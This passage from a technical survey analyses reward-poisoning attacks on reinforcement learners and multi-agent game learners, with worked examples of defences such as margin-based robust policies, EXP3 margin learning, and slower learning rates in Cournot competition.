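The main objection, which Banihashem and colleagues raise themselves, is that an attacker that knows the assumed limit can choose a margin slightly above it, and the learner will then do exactly what the attacker wants. The only protection against this is that a larger margin requires a larger change to the rewards.

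In the one-state example, the size of the change is (1 + ε)/√2, so beating a limit of 0.2 takes a change of about 0.85, and beating a limit of 0.5 takes about 1.06. The higher limit makes the attack 25% larger, but the most the learner can lose to a false alarm rises from 0.1 to 0.25. To deter an attacker willing to make a change of size 2, the learner would need a limit of about 1.83, and it could then lose more than 0.9 to a false alarm. With no limit, the learner would never fully trust the best-looking action, however far ahead it was. Banihashem and colleagues left the full game over the choice of margin and limit to later work. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) studied a learner that adjusts its limit over repeated rounds in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*.

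Even a learner with no limit is vulnerable to an attacker that changes the rewards slightly more than it has to. Suppose the true rewards of three actions are (0, 0.2, 1). The smallest change that puts action 1 ahead by 0.02 gives (0.51, 0.2, 0.49). The learner then suspects action 3, mixes it evenly with action 1 and earns 0.5. But the attacker could instead report (0.42, 0.40, 0.38), a change only about 7% larger. Action 2 is now closest to action 1, so the learner suspects action 2 and ignores action 3, the best action. It calculates a guarantee of 0.41 but earns 0.1. The guarantee fails because it covers only attackers that make the smallest possible change, and an attacker that knows about the defence has a reason to make a larger one.

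### True value without the original behaviour

The defence guarantees a value but doesn't restore the behaviour that would have been optimal without the attack. The theory covers a single learner, but the first game in this report shows how the defence can affect an equilibrium. While Row plays Up, Column's true rewards are 3 for Left and 1 for Right. An attacker that wants Column to play Right with a margin of 0.2 changes these to 1.9 and 2.1. If Column uses the defence, it plays each action half the time. Row's best response is still Up, which earns it 2 on average, against 1.5 for Down. Both learners then earn 2. They would earn 1 each if Column trusted the poisoned rewards, while in the original equilibrium Row earns 4 and Column earns 3.

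## Repeated play against a poisoner that learns

A learner that faces the same attacker many times can try different guesses about the attacker's margin and keep the ones that work, but the attacker can also adjust its margin. Nika and colleagues studied this contest with a learner that tunes the one-round defence by Banihashem and colleagues.

### What an attacker gains by watching

Zhang and colleagues had already shown why an attacker would want to adapt. Their learner uses Q-learning and sometimes tries a random action. A non-adaptive attacker fixes in advance a false reward for each state and action, then may have to wait for the learner to reach remote states by chance. This can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states.

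An adaptive attacker watches the learner's value estimates and uses rewards to lure it to the target state farthest from the start. The attacker changes rewards there until the learner prefers the target action, then moves on to the next target state without undoing what it has already taught the learner. In grid-like environments, this takes a polynomial number of steps if the attacker has few target states and can make large changes to the rewards.

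Zhang and colleagues tested this on chains of 3 to 12 states, where the attacker could change each reward by up to 2. The time needed to install the target policy grew roughly exponentially with chain length for the best non-adaptive attack they found, and linearly for the adaptive ones. On a five-state chain with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, an adaptive attack with a limit of 1 needed about 30 steps. They compare this with 9,430 steps for a non-adaptive attack, but that attack had a limit of only 0.2. When both kinds of attack had a limit of 0.1, adapting gave no advantage. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also reports that adaptive attackers did more damage than non-adaptive ones, in tasks with a single state.

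### A game over two margins

Each round of the game by Nika and colleagues goes as follows:

1. The attacker picks a margin and the learner picks the margin it will assume. Each draws at random from its own current probabilities, without seeing the other's choice.
2. The environment produces new true rewards. The attacker changes them as little as it can while putting its target policy ahead by its margin.
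3. The learner sees the poisoned rewards and computes the defence for the margin it has assumed.
4. The learner finds out how its policy scored under the true rewards. The attacker finds out the learner's policy, the margin it assumed and the probabilities it drew from.
5. Both sides update their probabilities.

The attacker has no budget limit and uses a no-regret algorithm. If the learner assumes too small a margin, it accepts the poisoned rewards and adopts the target policy. The learner's regret is the total true score it would have earned against the same attacks by always assuming the best single margin, minus the total it did earn.

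The learner's simplest algorithm, Exp3-DARP, uses EXP3 to choose the margin. EXP3 gives each of the D possible margins a weight, which starts at 1. It draws a margin with probability

(1 − η) × (the margin's share of the total weight) + η/D,

where η sets how fast it learns and how much it explores. It then divides the true score by the probability of the margin it drew, and multiplies that margin's weight by exp(η × result / D). Dividing by the probability makes up for the fact that EXP3 tries some margins less often than others.

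Suppose the learner can assume a margin of 0.2 or 0.4, and the attacker always uses 0.3. Assuming 0.4 gives a true score of 0.8, and assuming 0.2 gives only 0.1. For two margins and 20 rounds, the recommended η is about 0.2. The first three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Probability of assuming 0.4 | Margin drawn | True score | Score divided by probability | New weight of that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
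| 1 | 0.500 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.174 |
| 2 | 0.532 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 1.022 |
| 3 | 0.528 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.52 | 1.366 |

The learner now assumes 0.4 with probability 0.558. Even a poor score raises a margin's weight a little, but a better score raises it more.

Whatever the attacker does, Exp3-DARP's regret over T rounds grows at most like √(T D ln D), where D is the number of margins. With 20 margins and scores between 0 and 1, the standard EXP3 bound is about 2,000 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.2 per round, and it falls to 0.02 per round over a million rounds.

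Even with more information, a learner cannot guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the square root of T. Nika and colleagues prove this with an attacker that always reports rewards of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. Action 1 actually always pays 0.5, and action 2 pays 0 or 1 on a fair coin flip. Some defence parameters lead the learner to action 1 and the rest to action 2. Every learner therefore expects 0.5 per round, even if it sees all past rewards and the attacker's probabilities. Regret compares this with the best parameter in hindsight, which leads to whichever action happened to earn more. Over 10,000 rounds, that action earns about 5,020 on average and the learner 5,000, so the expected regret is about 20, and it grows with the square root of T. Fuller feedback does reduce the effect of having many parameters, from √(D ln D) to √(ln D).

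### Faster learning when rewards are random

Nika and colleagues' other algorithm, OMDUCB-DARP, is for environments that draw the true rewards independently from the same distribution in every round. After each round, the learner must see the full true rewards and the attacker's probabilities. It also knows the attack method, so it can calculate how each assumed margin would have scored against each margin the attacker could have used. It averages these scores over all past rounds and predicts that the attacker's next probabilities will be close to the last ones. It then shifts its own probabilities towards the margins that score best against that prediction.

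The regret bound depends on how much the attacker's probabilities change from round to round. Nika and colleagues derive three rates:

| Attacker | Growth of the learner's regret |
|---|---|
| Never changes its margin | log T |
| Uses Hedge, a relative of EXP3 that sees the result of every option | T^(1/4) |
| Uses an algorithm that also predicts the learner's next move | T^(1/3) |

The last two rates, which ignore logarithmic factors, require the attacker to learn in small steps, because the bound depends on the sum of the squared changes in its probabilities. An attacker that moves all its probability to a different margin in every round adds 4 to this sum each round, and the bound no longer improves on the square root. An attacker also has little reason to reveal its probabilities.

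Part of the improvement comes from an easier benchmark. The learner now competes with the margin that is best on average, instead of the one that turned out best in hindsight. In the coin-flip example, all parameters are equally good on average, so every learner has zero regret by this measure.

Even with this benchmark, the rates cannot hold for every reward distribution. Suppose the attacker never changes its margin, and the learner's two options score 1 with probabilities 0.5005 and 0.4995, and 0 otherwise. Over a million rounds, the formula limits regret to about 10, with 95% confidence. But the learner doesn't know which option is better, so its best strategy is to pick the one that is ahead so far. On average, it will still pick the worse option in nearly a fifth of rounds and lose about 186.

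The proof goes wrong where it replaces the true costs with optimistic estimates. The estimates add the same allowance to every option, so the allowance cancels out when the learner compares options, and the ordinary estimation error remains. Fast learning is still plausible when one option is clearly better.

### What the learner has to know

Nika and colleagues also prove that some learners with less information have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. One such learner ignores the rewards it sees at the start of a round and relies on true rewards from earlier rounds. Suppose nobody attacks and the true rewards of two actions are either (1, 0) or (0, 1), chosen at random each round. A learner that looks at the current rewards earns 1 every round. A learner that relies on past rewards earns 0.5 per round on average, because they don't help it predict the current ones.

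Another learner uses the poisoned rewards and past rounds, but doesn't know how the attacker changes rewards. In one example, the true rewards of three actions are (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) or (0.5, 0.3, 0.7), with equal probability. To promote action 2, the attacker turns both into (0.5, 0.7, 0.3), using a different method for each. A defender who knows which method the attacker used can recover the true rewards and earn 0.7. Without that knowledge, the best choice is always action 1, which earns 0.6 on average, or 0.1 less per round. Nika and colleagues give the loss as 0.55, but 0.55 is what a learner earns on average by mixing actions 1 and 3 evenly.

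Exp3-DARP is vulnerable to the same trick because it assumes a single known attack method. It can learn the attacker's margin, but it cannot detect that the attacker has started changing rewards in a different way.

### Three simulated tasks

Nika and colleagues tested both algorithms on a one-state task with seven actions and on versions of the navigation and grid tasks that Banihashem and colleagues had used. The attacker and the learner chose from the same 20 margins, ranging from 0 to 0.95. The attacker was penalised mainly for how far the learner's policy was from the target, and very little for the size of the changes to rewards.

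In the tests with changing rewards, which lasted 10,000 rounds each, Exp3-DARP's regret levelled off in all three tasks. Regret kept rising linearly for a learner with no defence and for one that always assumed a margin of 0.5. In the navigation task, Nika and colleagues also ran EXP3 directly on the 512 possible policies, ignoring the poisoned rewards, and its regret began to level off only very late. They didn't try this on the grid, which has about 69 billion policies. In the tests with random rewards, OMDUCB-DARP settled within 100 rounds on all three tasks, and within about 30 on the grid.

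These baselines are weak. In the seven-action task, the learner's policy was near-optimal whenever it assumed a margin at least as large as the attacker's. Always assuming 0.95 would therefore have worked well without any learning, but the fixed defence in the tests assumed 0.5. In the navigation task, assuming too large a margin lowered the score, so there was more to gain from learning.

A learner with low regret can also do badly if every option on its list is poor. If the attacker used a margin of 1, all 20 assumed margins would be too small, and the learner would follow the target policy with zero regret. The same problem can arise if the attacker makes slightly larger changes than it needs to, because such changes can defeat the one-round defence whatever margin the learner assumes.

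### When the attacker can also alter the score

Exp3-DARP relies on the learner seeing its true score after each round. This is reasonable if, say, a company trains on customer ratings that anyone can fake but later checks its actual revenue. An attacker that could also alter this score would control the feedback the learner uses.

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, show how little the attacker needs to alter. Their learner sees losses between 0 and 1 and tries to keep them low. As in the attack on game players by Ma, Wu and Zhu, the attacker leaves the loss unchanged when the learner picks the target action. Otherwise it reports the maximum loss of 1. In one test, the true loss was 0.5 for the target action and 0 for the alternative. Over a million rounds, EXP3 picked the target 1.5% of the time without an attack and 98.5% of the time under attack. The attacker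 changed the losses by an average of only about 0.01 per round.

In the margin game, the attacker could likewise report a score of 0 whenever the learner assumed a useful margin, and Exp3-DARP would learn to assume a useless one.

Ma and Zhou also attacked a version of EXP3 that allows for a certain total amount of corruption. With an allowance of 1,000 over the million rounds, the algorithm still picked the target 98.3% of the time. With an allowance of about 250,000, it picked the target 63.2% of the time, and the average alteration rose to 0.37 per round. In both cases, the attacker's total alteration exceeded the allowance.

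### How the attacker would have responded

Even when the scores are genuine, ordinary regret ignores how the attacker would have reacted to a different margin. Policy regret counts those reactions:

Policy regret is the most the learner could have earned by using one margin throughout, with the attacker responding to that margin, minus what the learner actually earned.

Suppose the attacker poisons in a given round only if the learner assumed a small margin in the round before. Assuming a large margin blocks the target policy, so the attacker gives up, but it always lowers the learner's own score by 0.1:

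| | Attacker poisons | Attacker does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner assumes a small margin** | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Learner assumes a large margin** | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A learner that always assumes the small margin earns 0.4 per round. The large margin would have earned 0.3 against the same attacks, so the learner has no ordinary regret. But if it had always assumed the large margin, the attacker would have stopped and the learner would have earned 0.8, so its policy regret is 0.4 per round.

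EXP3 wrongly favours the small margin here, because the benefit of a large margin comes one round later and EXP3 attributes it to the margin used in that round. The conversion by Arora and colleagues fixes this by keeping the same margin for a batch of rounds and giving EXP3 only the batch's average score. With batches of ten rounds, switching to the large margin scores 0.3 in the first round and 0.8 in the other nine, an average of 0.75. Switching back to the small margin scores 0.9 in the first round and 0.4 in the other nine, an average of 0.45, so EXP3 learns to choose the large margin.

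Batching slows learning, so the bound on policy regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. With 20 margins, a million rounds and an attacker that remembers one round, the leading term of the bound is about 0.15 per round.

The conversion requires an attacker with a limited memory. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary without this limit, which remembers the learner's first action and punishes the learner forever if that action was the wrong one. The learner's ordinary regret is zero because its later actions make no difference, but its policy regret grows in proportion to T.

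They also describe an adversary that sets the loss of each action equal to the probability with which EXP3 is about to choose it. EXP3 ends up choosing evenly among its actions and keeps losing, although any fixed action would have lost less and less per round. The attacker in the margin game sees the learner's probabilities, so it has the information it needs for this attack, but it may not be able to control the learner's losses well enough by choosing a margin.

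That attacker also learns from the whole history of play, so its memory isn't limited. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) offers some reassurance about such attackers. It proves that if both sides use no-regret algorithms that change slowly, as EXP3 does, then each side also has low policy regret over a short window. Slow algorithms barely react to the other side's last few moves, so changing those moves would not have gained much. But the window must be much shorter than √T rounds, where T is the length of the game, and √T is only 100 in a game of 10,000 rounds. If the attacker would give up only after the learner had assumed a large margin for thousands of rounds, this result doesn't count the learner's missed opportunity to make it give up.

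Policy regret also connects repeated play with commitment. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, note that if the opponent always best-responds to the learner's current policy, the benchmark in policy regret is the Stackelberg value. A learner with low policy regret then earns nearly as much as if it had known the best commitment from the start. They also prove that achieving low policy regret can require trying a huge number of policies, even if the opponent remembers only the current one. Learning becomes efficient if the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, but an attacker could slow the learner down by responding differently to them.

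### Low regret without equilibrium

If both sides have low regret and the game stays the same, their average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, but their strategies in individual rounds may never settle. Suppose each side chooses between the same two margins, and the learner earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, while the attacker wants the opposite. They could alternate forever between matching and mismatching, with each side using each margin half the time. Neither would have any regret, since sticking to either margin would also have produced a match half the time, but in every round one side would gain by switching.

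Nika and colleagues study a game in which the true rewards may also change every round, so there may be no fixed equilibrium to approach. They prove a bound on the learner's regret and do not claim that play converges.

Low regret can even rule out a better equilibrium. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each. If both cooperate at first and then copy each other's last move, they earn 0.6 each. These strategies form an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, but each player's ordinary regret keeps growing, because it is calculated as if the other player would have kept cooperating after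 a defection.

Liu and colleagues propose a version of regret in which both the other players and the comparison strategy can respond to past play. By this measure, the cooperating players have low regret. A learner might use the same idea to reach a truce with an attacker that has something to lose by poisoning. It would not help against a purely hostile attacker, which has nothing to gain from a truce.

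## Slower learning when one player's payoffs are altered

In some games, suitable algorithms bring every player's strategy to a single Nash equilibrium and keep it there. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, asked whether this still happens when an attacker alters the payoffs that one player sees. Their defence, unlike those by McMahan, Banihashem and their colleagues, aims to restore the original game's equilibrium by making the players learn more slowly. It works only if the total alteration grows slowly enough.

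### A market with one equilibrium

Their main example is Cournot competition, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In their version, firm i produces xᵢ at a cost of 1 per unit, and its profit is

uᵢ = xᵢ(10 − 0.05S) − xᵢ,

where S is the total output of all firms. Producing slightly more changes the firm's profit at a rate of

vᵢ = 9 − 0.05(S + xᵢ) per unit.

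The firm's best response makes this zero, so S + xᵢ = 180. If all n firms do the same, each produces 180/(n + 1). With ten firms, each produces 180/11, or about 16.4, and earns about 13.4 per round.

Cournot competition is strongly monotone, which roughly means that when players move away from a set of strategies, their incentives change in a way that pushes them back. Suppose each firm changes its output by dᵢ, so that total output changes by D. Firm i's marginal profit vᵢ then changes by −0.05(D + dᵢ). Multiplying each firm's change in output by its change in marginal profit and adding up the results gives

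−0.05(D² + Σdᵢ²), which is at most −0.05 Σdᵢ².

A game is strongly monotone if this sum is always at most −β Σdᵢ² for some positive β. This game meets the condition with β = 0.05. A strongly monotone game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and players can find it by repeatedly adjusting their strategies in whichever direction raises their own payoffs. But the firms don't know the formulas above. Each sees only its own profit after every round, so it has to experiment to find out which direction raises it.

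### Shifting one firm's best response

The attacker picks one firm, say firm 1, and a shift δ. It knows firm 1's true profit function, sees what all the firms produce, and changes firm 1's reported profit after each round. For given outputs of the other firms, it reports

ũ₁(x₁) = u₁(x₁ + δ) + Δ.

The first term makes firm 1's profit appear to peak at an output δ below its true best response. The second moves the whole false curve up or down so that its peak lies on the true curve. In the Cournot game, this means changing the reported profit by

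−0.1δ × (x₁ − lowered best response).

Suppose δ is 5 and the other nine firms each produce their equilibrium quantity of 16.4. Firm 1's true best response is also 16.4, and the attacker wants it to produce 11.4.

| Firm 1's output | True profit | Attacker's change | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4 | 13.4 | −2.5 | 10.9 |
| 11.4 | 12.1 | 0 | 12.1 |
| 6.4 | 8.4 | +2.5 | 10.9 |

Firm 1 therefore cuts its output to 11.4. This raises the price, so the other firms produce more, which lowers firm 1's best response further. To find where this ends, let y be the output of each of the other firms. They still want total output plus their own output to equal 180, so

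x₁ + 10y = 180, or x₁ = 180 − 10y.

Firm 1's true best response is (180 − 9y)/2, and the attacker lowers it by 5, so

x₁ = 85 − 4.5y.

Combining the two gives 5.5y = 95. The other firms each produce about 17.3 and firm 1 produces about 7.3. Firm 1's true profit falls from 13.4 to 6.3, while each of the others now earns 14.9. A rival would therefore gain from mounting this attack.

If the attacker alters only firm 1's profits, it can shift the firms' outputs in only one pattern, with firm 1's output changing ten times as much as each other firm's and in the opposite direction. Yao and colleagues prove that in Cournot games, an attacker that alters every firm's profits can move the outputs in any direction. For example, lowering all ten best responses by 27.5 would cut each firm's output by 5 and raise its profit from 13.4 to 37.7, much as a cartel would.

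### Why the attack becomes cheaper

At the new equilibrium, firm 1 produces its lowered best response, so the attacker reports firm 1's true profit. Until then, the attacker changes the reported profit in proportion to the distance between firm 1's output and that lowered best response. The changes therefore shrink as play settles, as in the game redesign attack, but here the attacker alters only one player's payoffs.

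The attack works against any algorithm that reliably converges in strongly monotone games, because the false profits define another strongly monotone game and the firms converge to its equilibrium instead. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the firms use or what the other firms earn.

Suppose that, without an attack, the algorithm's expected squared distance from equilibrium shrinks like t^(−2α) after t rounds. Yao and colleagues prove that the expected total change over T rounds then grows at most like T^(1 − 2α/3). The fastest possible algorithm with this feedback has α = 1/4, which gives a bound of T^(5/6). The bound on the average change per round therefore shrinks like T^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds.

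They also prove a lower bound on how far the equilibrium moves, but it is very loose. In the ten-firm example, the bound is about 0.45 and the actual distance is about 9.5.

The theorem limits the size of δ according to how much the curvature of the attacked player's payoff varies. In Cournot competition the curvature is constant, so this condition allows any δ. In a Tullock contest, players exert effort to win a prize, and each player's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. The condition is more restrictive there, and the largest δ for which the theorem guarantees success shrinks as the number of players grows.

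### Slowing down to recover the original equilibrium

The defence adjusts the learning rate of MD-SCB, the fastest of these algorithms. In each round, a firm takes a random test step up or down from its current output and sees its profit. It divides the profit by the size of the step and reverses the sign if the step was down. Averaged over both directions, the result estimates how steeply profit rises with output. The firm then adjusts its output accordingly.

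An attacker can bias this estimate by subtracting 0.1 from the profit whenever the firm steps up and adding 0.1 whenever it steps down. The estimated slope is then wrong by 0.1 if the test step is 1, and by 1 if the test step is 0.1. Random errors of the same size would cancel out over time, but these don't because the attacker sees each step before changing the profit.

Larger test steps therefore protect against false profits, but a firm that keeps taking large test steps is not at equilibrium. Yao and colleagues control this trade-off with a learning rate proportional to t^(−φ). A higher φ makes the firms adjust their outputs less after each round and lets their test steps shrink more slowly.

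Suppose the attacker's total change up to any round t is at most of order t^ρ. Ignoring constants, the expected squared distance from the original equilibrium after T rounds is then at most the largest of

T^(φ − 1), T^(−φ) and T^(ρ − (1 + φ)/2).

The first term comes from the test steps and the last from the false profits. If ρ is at least 1/4, the best choice is φ = (2ρ + 1)/3, which gives a bound of T^(2(ρ − 1)/3). This bound shrinks towards zero as T grows whenever ρ is below 1, so the firms return to the original equilibrium.

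| Growth of the total change | Best φ | Bound on squared distance | Extra rounds for a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^0.25 or slower | 0.50 | T^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| T^0.5 | 0.67 | T^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| T^0.75 | 0.83 | T^(−1/6) | 1 million times as many |
| T^0.9 | 0.93 | T^(−1/15) | 10¹⁵ times as many |

The firms may converge faster than these bounds guarantee, but a T^0.9 bound has little practical value. All the firms also have to slow down, because none of them knows whose profits the attacker is changing.

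Recovery is possible because the average change per round shrinks to zero, so the true profits eventually outweigh the changes. If the attacker changed profits by a fixed amount in every round, the total change would grow in proportion to T and the guarantee would no longer hold. The firms might then be unable to distinguish the poisoned game from a genuine one, as Column was in the first example.

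Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must estimate ρ in advance. The estimate doesn't have to be exact. A designer who prepares for a ρ of 0.5 sets φ to 2/3, and the firms still converge if the true ρ is below 0.83. But a designer can't determine ρ from a finite record, even one that shows every change. For example, changes that total 1,000 after 10,000 rounds could come from a total that grows like T^0.75, which the defence can handle, or from a change of 0.1 in every round, which it can't.

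### How much corruption is too much

For a given speed α, MD-SCB can withstand total payoff changes that grow like T^ρ, where T is the number of rounds and ρ is any exponent below 1 − α. The attack needs total changes that grow no faster than T^(1 − 2α/3). At the fastest speed, α = 1/4, these limits on the exponent are 0.75 and about 0.83. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, they correspond to total changes of about 32,000 and 100,000.

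Yao and colleagues left open what happens between these limits, and whether an attacker gains by seeing the algorithm before it designs the attack. Such an attacker might manage with a smaller total, because it could tailor its attack to the firms' algorithm instead of needing one that works against every algorithm of a given speed.

A simpler step in the attack proof closes the gap. The attacker's change in each round is at most a constant times the distance between the firms' current outputs and the new equilibrium. The average distance can't exceed the square root of the average squared distance, so it shrinks at least as fast as t^(−α). Over T rounds, the changes add up to order T^(1 − α), or T^0.75 at the fastest rate. This matches what MD-SCB can withstand, so in terms of exponents, seeing the details of the algorithm doesn't help the attacker.

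The outcome depends on whether the attacker can still raise its budget after the firms have set their learning speed. Any algorithm that converges at one of these rates can be successfully attacked with a total budget that grows more slowly than T, but for any budget that grows like T^ρ with ρ below 1, some learning rate restores the original equilibrium. For example, firms that commit to a speed of α = 0.05 can withstand budgets up to nearly T^0.95, but an attacker with a budget of T^0.95 can still move them away from that equilibrium.

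Slower learning is not always more robust to altered payoffs. MAMD, an older algorithm, has a top speed of α = 1/6 and a guarantee that covers total alterations up to nearly T^0.67, so it is both slower and less robust than MD-SCB at its fastest. Running MAMD below its top speed weakens this guarantee.

An attacker that only wants to delay convergence needs to change the payoffs less. It can attack for the first √T rounds and then stop, which adds about as much error as MD-SCB would accumulate over all T rounds without an attack. The total change to the payoffs is then about T^0.42, by Yao and colleagues' bound. At its fastest setting, MD-SCB keeps its full speed if this total grows more slowly than T^0.25.

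### Simulations with 10, 50 and 100 firms

Yao and colleagues simulated the attack on firm 1 in markets of 10, 50 and 100 firms, with 20 runs of each. Without an attack, the distance from the original equilibrium kept falling. Under attack, it levelled off above zero in all three markets. Faster settings of MD-SCB needed a smaller total change, as the theory predicts. Results were similar when the firms had different costs.

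In the ten-firm market, the attack on the slowest setting changed profits by a total of roughly 400,000 in fewer than 20,000 rounds. That is an average of about 20 per round, more than the 13.4 that a firm earns in equilibrium. The total can therefore grow slowly even when the changes are very conspicuous for thousands of rounds.

Yao and colleagues also report that the attack moved MD-SCB less in larger markets, which they see as support for their theory. The exact equilibria suggest another explanation. Output can't be negative, and a shift of 10 pushes firm 1 to zero in all three markets, so its output can fall only by the amount it originally produced, which was 16.4 with 10 firms, 3.5 with 50 and 1.8 with 100. Without this limit, the same shift would move the equilibrium by between 19 and 20 in each market.

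The change the attacker must make to firm 1's profit also stops shrinking once firm 1 reaches zero, because the lowered best response is then negative and firm 1 can never reach it. The change stays at about 1 per round with 10 firms and 9 per round with 100. Avoiding this requires δ to be at most 90/n, which is 9 with 10 firms and 0.9 with 100.

An appendix gives the shift as −10, which would make firm 1 produce more. Firm 1 is able to increase its output, so the equilibrium should move by nearly the same distance in all three markets. But the appendix reports a smaller effect with more firms, perhaps because the firms had not finished learning.

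The simulations measured how much the attacker changed the payoffs but did not limit that amount. They show that slower learning forces the attacker to change the payoffs more, but they do not test whether it brings the firms back to the original equilibrium when the attacker can make only limited changes.

### Other limits on corruption

The attack on firm 1 needs only a small total change to its reported profits, partly because the firm sees only the profit from the output it chose. At the poisoned equilibrium, firm 1's true best response is an output of 12.3. The attacker has to understate the profit from that output by 2.5 when firm 1 chooses it, but firm 1 rarely produces that much. If firm 1 could see what every output would have earned, the attacker would have to understate this profit in every round, and the total change would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

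*Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) studies players with this fuller feedback, who may depart from the algorithm as well as receive false payoffs. In two-player zero-sum games, a player's regret grows in proportion to its own total corruption, but only with the square root of its opponent's. If one player's corruption totals 10,000 over a million rounds, then, ignoring constants, it adds 10,000 to that player's regret and 100 to the other's. The players' average strategies then form an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than about 0.01 per round by switching.

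Those methods require the players to know the range of possible payoffs. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) removes this requirement for two-player zero-sum games and keeps the protection against corruption. Its version for multiplayer general-sum games loses the square-root protection.

These results concern average play, not the strategies in individual rounds. Zhou, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest*, prove that the strategies themselves settle on a Nash equilibrium in certain games of conflict, including two-player zero-sum games, if the game has finitely many equilibria. Players may depart from the algorithm, but their total departure must stay finite even if play never ends. Departures of size 1/t² in round t meet this condition because they never add up to more than about 1.65, but departures of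 size 1/t don't, because their total grows without limit, even though it is only about 14 after a million rounds. Yao and colleagues allow the total to keep growing, but their result covers false payoffs and a different class of games.

Even without an attack, players' current strategies can take longer to approach equilibrium than their average strategies. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) considers two-player zero-sum games in which players see only the payoffs of the actions they take. After t rounds, the gap from equilibrium can shrink like t^(−1/2) for average strategies, but the best possible expected rate for current strategies is t^(−1/3). Making the gap ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as many rounds for current strategies, compared with 100 times as many for average strategies. If players can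 also see their opponent's actions, current strategies can reach the t^(−1/2) rate too.

Another kind of guarantee requires a limit on each payoff change instead of on their total. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) studies potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from changing their own action. The players use log-linear learning, which favours the best action more strongly the higher its parameter β. They still reach an approximate equilibrium even if the errors never stop, as long as no payoff is ever wrong by more than 1/(2β), which is 0.02 when β is 25. A closer approximation can require a higher β, which lowers this limit.

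When agents learn from a stored dataset, it is natural to limit the fraction of records the attacker can change. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker has corrupted a fraction ε of the human preference data from which several agents learn. If the data cover only a Nash equilibrium and each player's departures from it, the paper's bound on the distance from equilibrium grows like √ε, so corrupting 1% of the data gives a bound proportional to 0.1. Collecting more data with the same share of corruption doesn't remove this error. The method is too slow to compute in practice, so the paper also gives a faster one that finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

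### A rival that copies the test steps

A dishonest competitor can move the equilibrium without altering anyone's profits. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2024) describes a player that knows how its competitors vary their actions to test the market and adds matching variations to its own actions.

Suppose the Cournot market has only two firms and no upper limit on output. In equilibrium, each produces 60 and earns 180. Now suppose that whenever firm 1 takes a test step, firm 2 takes the same step. When firm 1 tests a higher output, the price falls twice as far as it would have from firm 1's step alone, so firm 1 concludes that expanding is less profitable than it is. Its learning settles where 3x₁ + x₂ = 180, while firm 2 still plays its true best response, where x₁ + 2x₂ = 180. Firm 1 then produces 36 and earns about 130, while firm 2 produces 72 and earns about 259.

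*Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* also gives conditions under which a game is immune to this kind of deception. Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025), in *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems*, extend the analysis to markets where many firms set prices. The deceived firm can misjudge how attractive its competitors' products are and set a bad price. The paper gives conditions under which the firms settle on a Nash equilibrium of a different game.

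Firm 1's reported profits are all genuine, so the total change counted in the defence theorem by Yao and colleagues is zero. The theorem still doesn't protect firm 1, because it assumes that every firm follows the algorithm. However, firm 2 can copy firm 1's test steps in the same round only if it knows them in advance. It could not do so reliably if firm 1 drew the steps at random, as MD-SCB does, and kept them secret.

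## Teams in which an attacker may control some members

An attacker that takes over part of a team can do harm without altering anyone's rewards, just as the rival that copied firm 1's test steps could. In the work below, several agents train together and are then deployed with fixed policies. The attacker takes control of one or more of them only after deployment, and chooses their actions. It acts only through the agents it controls, unlike an attacker that plants hostile messages between honest agents.

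The honest agents here have stopped learning, so this is not poisoning, but their decision is similar to Row's in the first example. An honest agent knows that a teammate might be hostile, just as Row knew that Column might have learned from false rewards. The agent can prepare for the worst or try to infer from a teammate's behaviour whether to trust that teammate. The idea of a guaranteed value also applies unchanged.

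These defences rely on a safe training period, which a learner facing a poisoner doesn't have. The teams train in simulators with true rewards, where designers can stage as many practice attacks as they like and know which agent was hostile in each. The results also don't cover agents that keep learning once they are in use.

### When any teammate may be corrupt

Suppose three agents each choose between Join and Solo. Joining pays 3 if all three join and nothing otherwise, while Solo always pays 1. Each agent's own reward is therefore:

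| | Both others join | One other joins | Neither other joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Join** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent plays Solo** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all three agents join, none gains by switching to Solo, because its reward would fall from 3 to 1. Suppose an attacker controls one agent and wants the other two to earn as little as possible. The controlled agent plays Solo, and the two honest agents get 0 each if they still join. Either of them could then gain 1 by switching to Solo, so joining is no longer an equilibrium for them.

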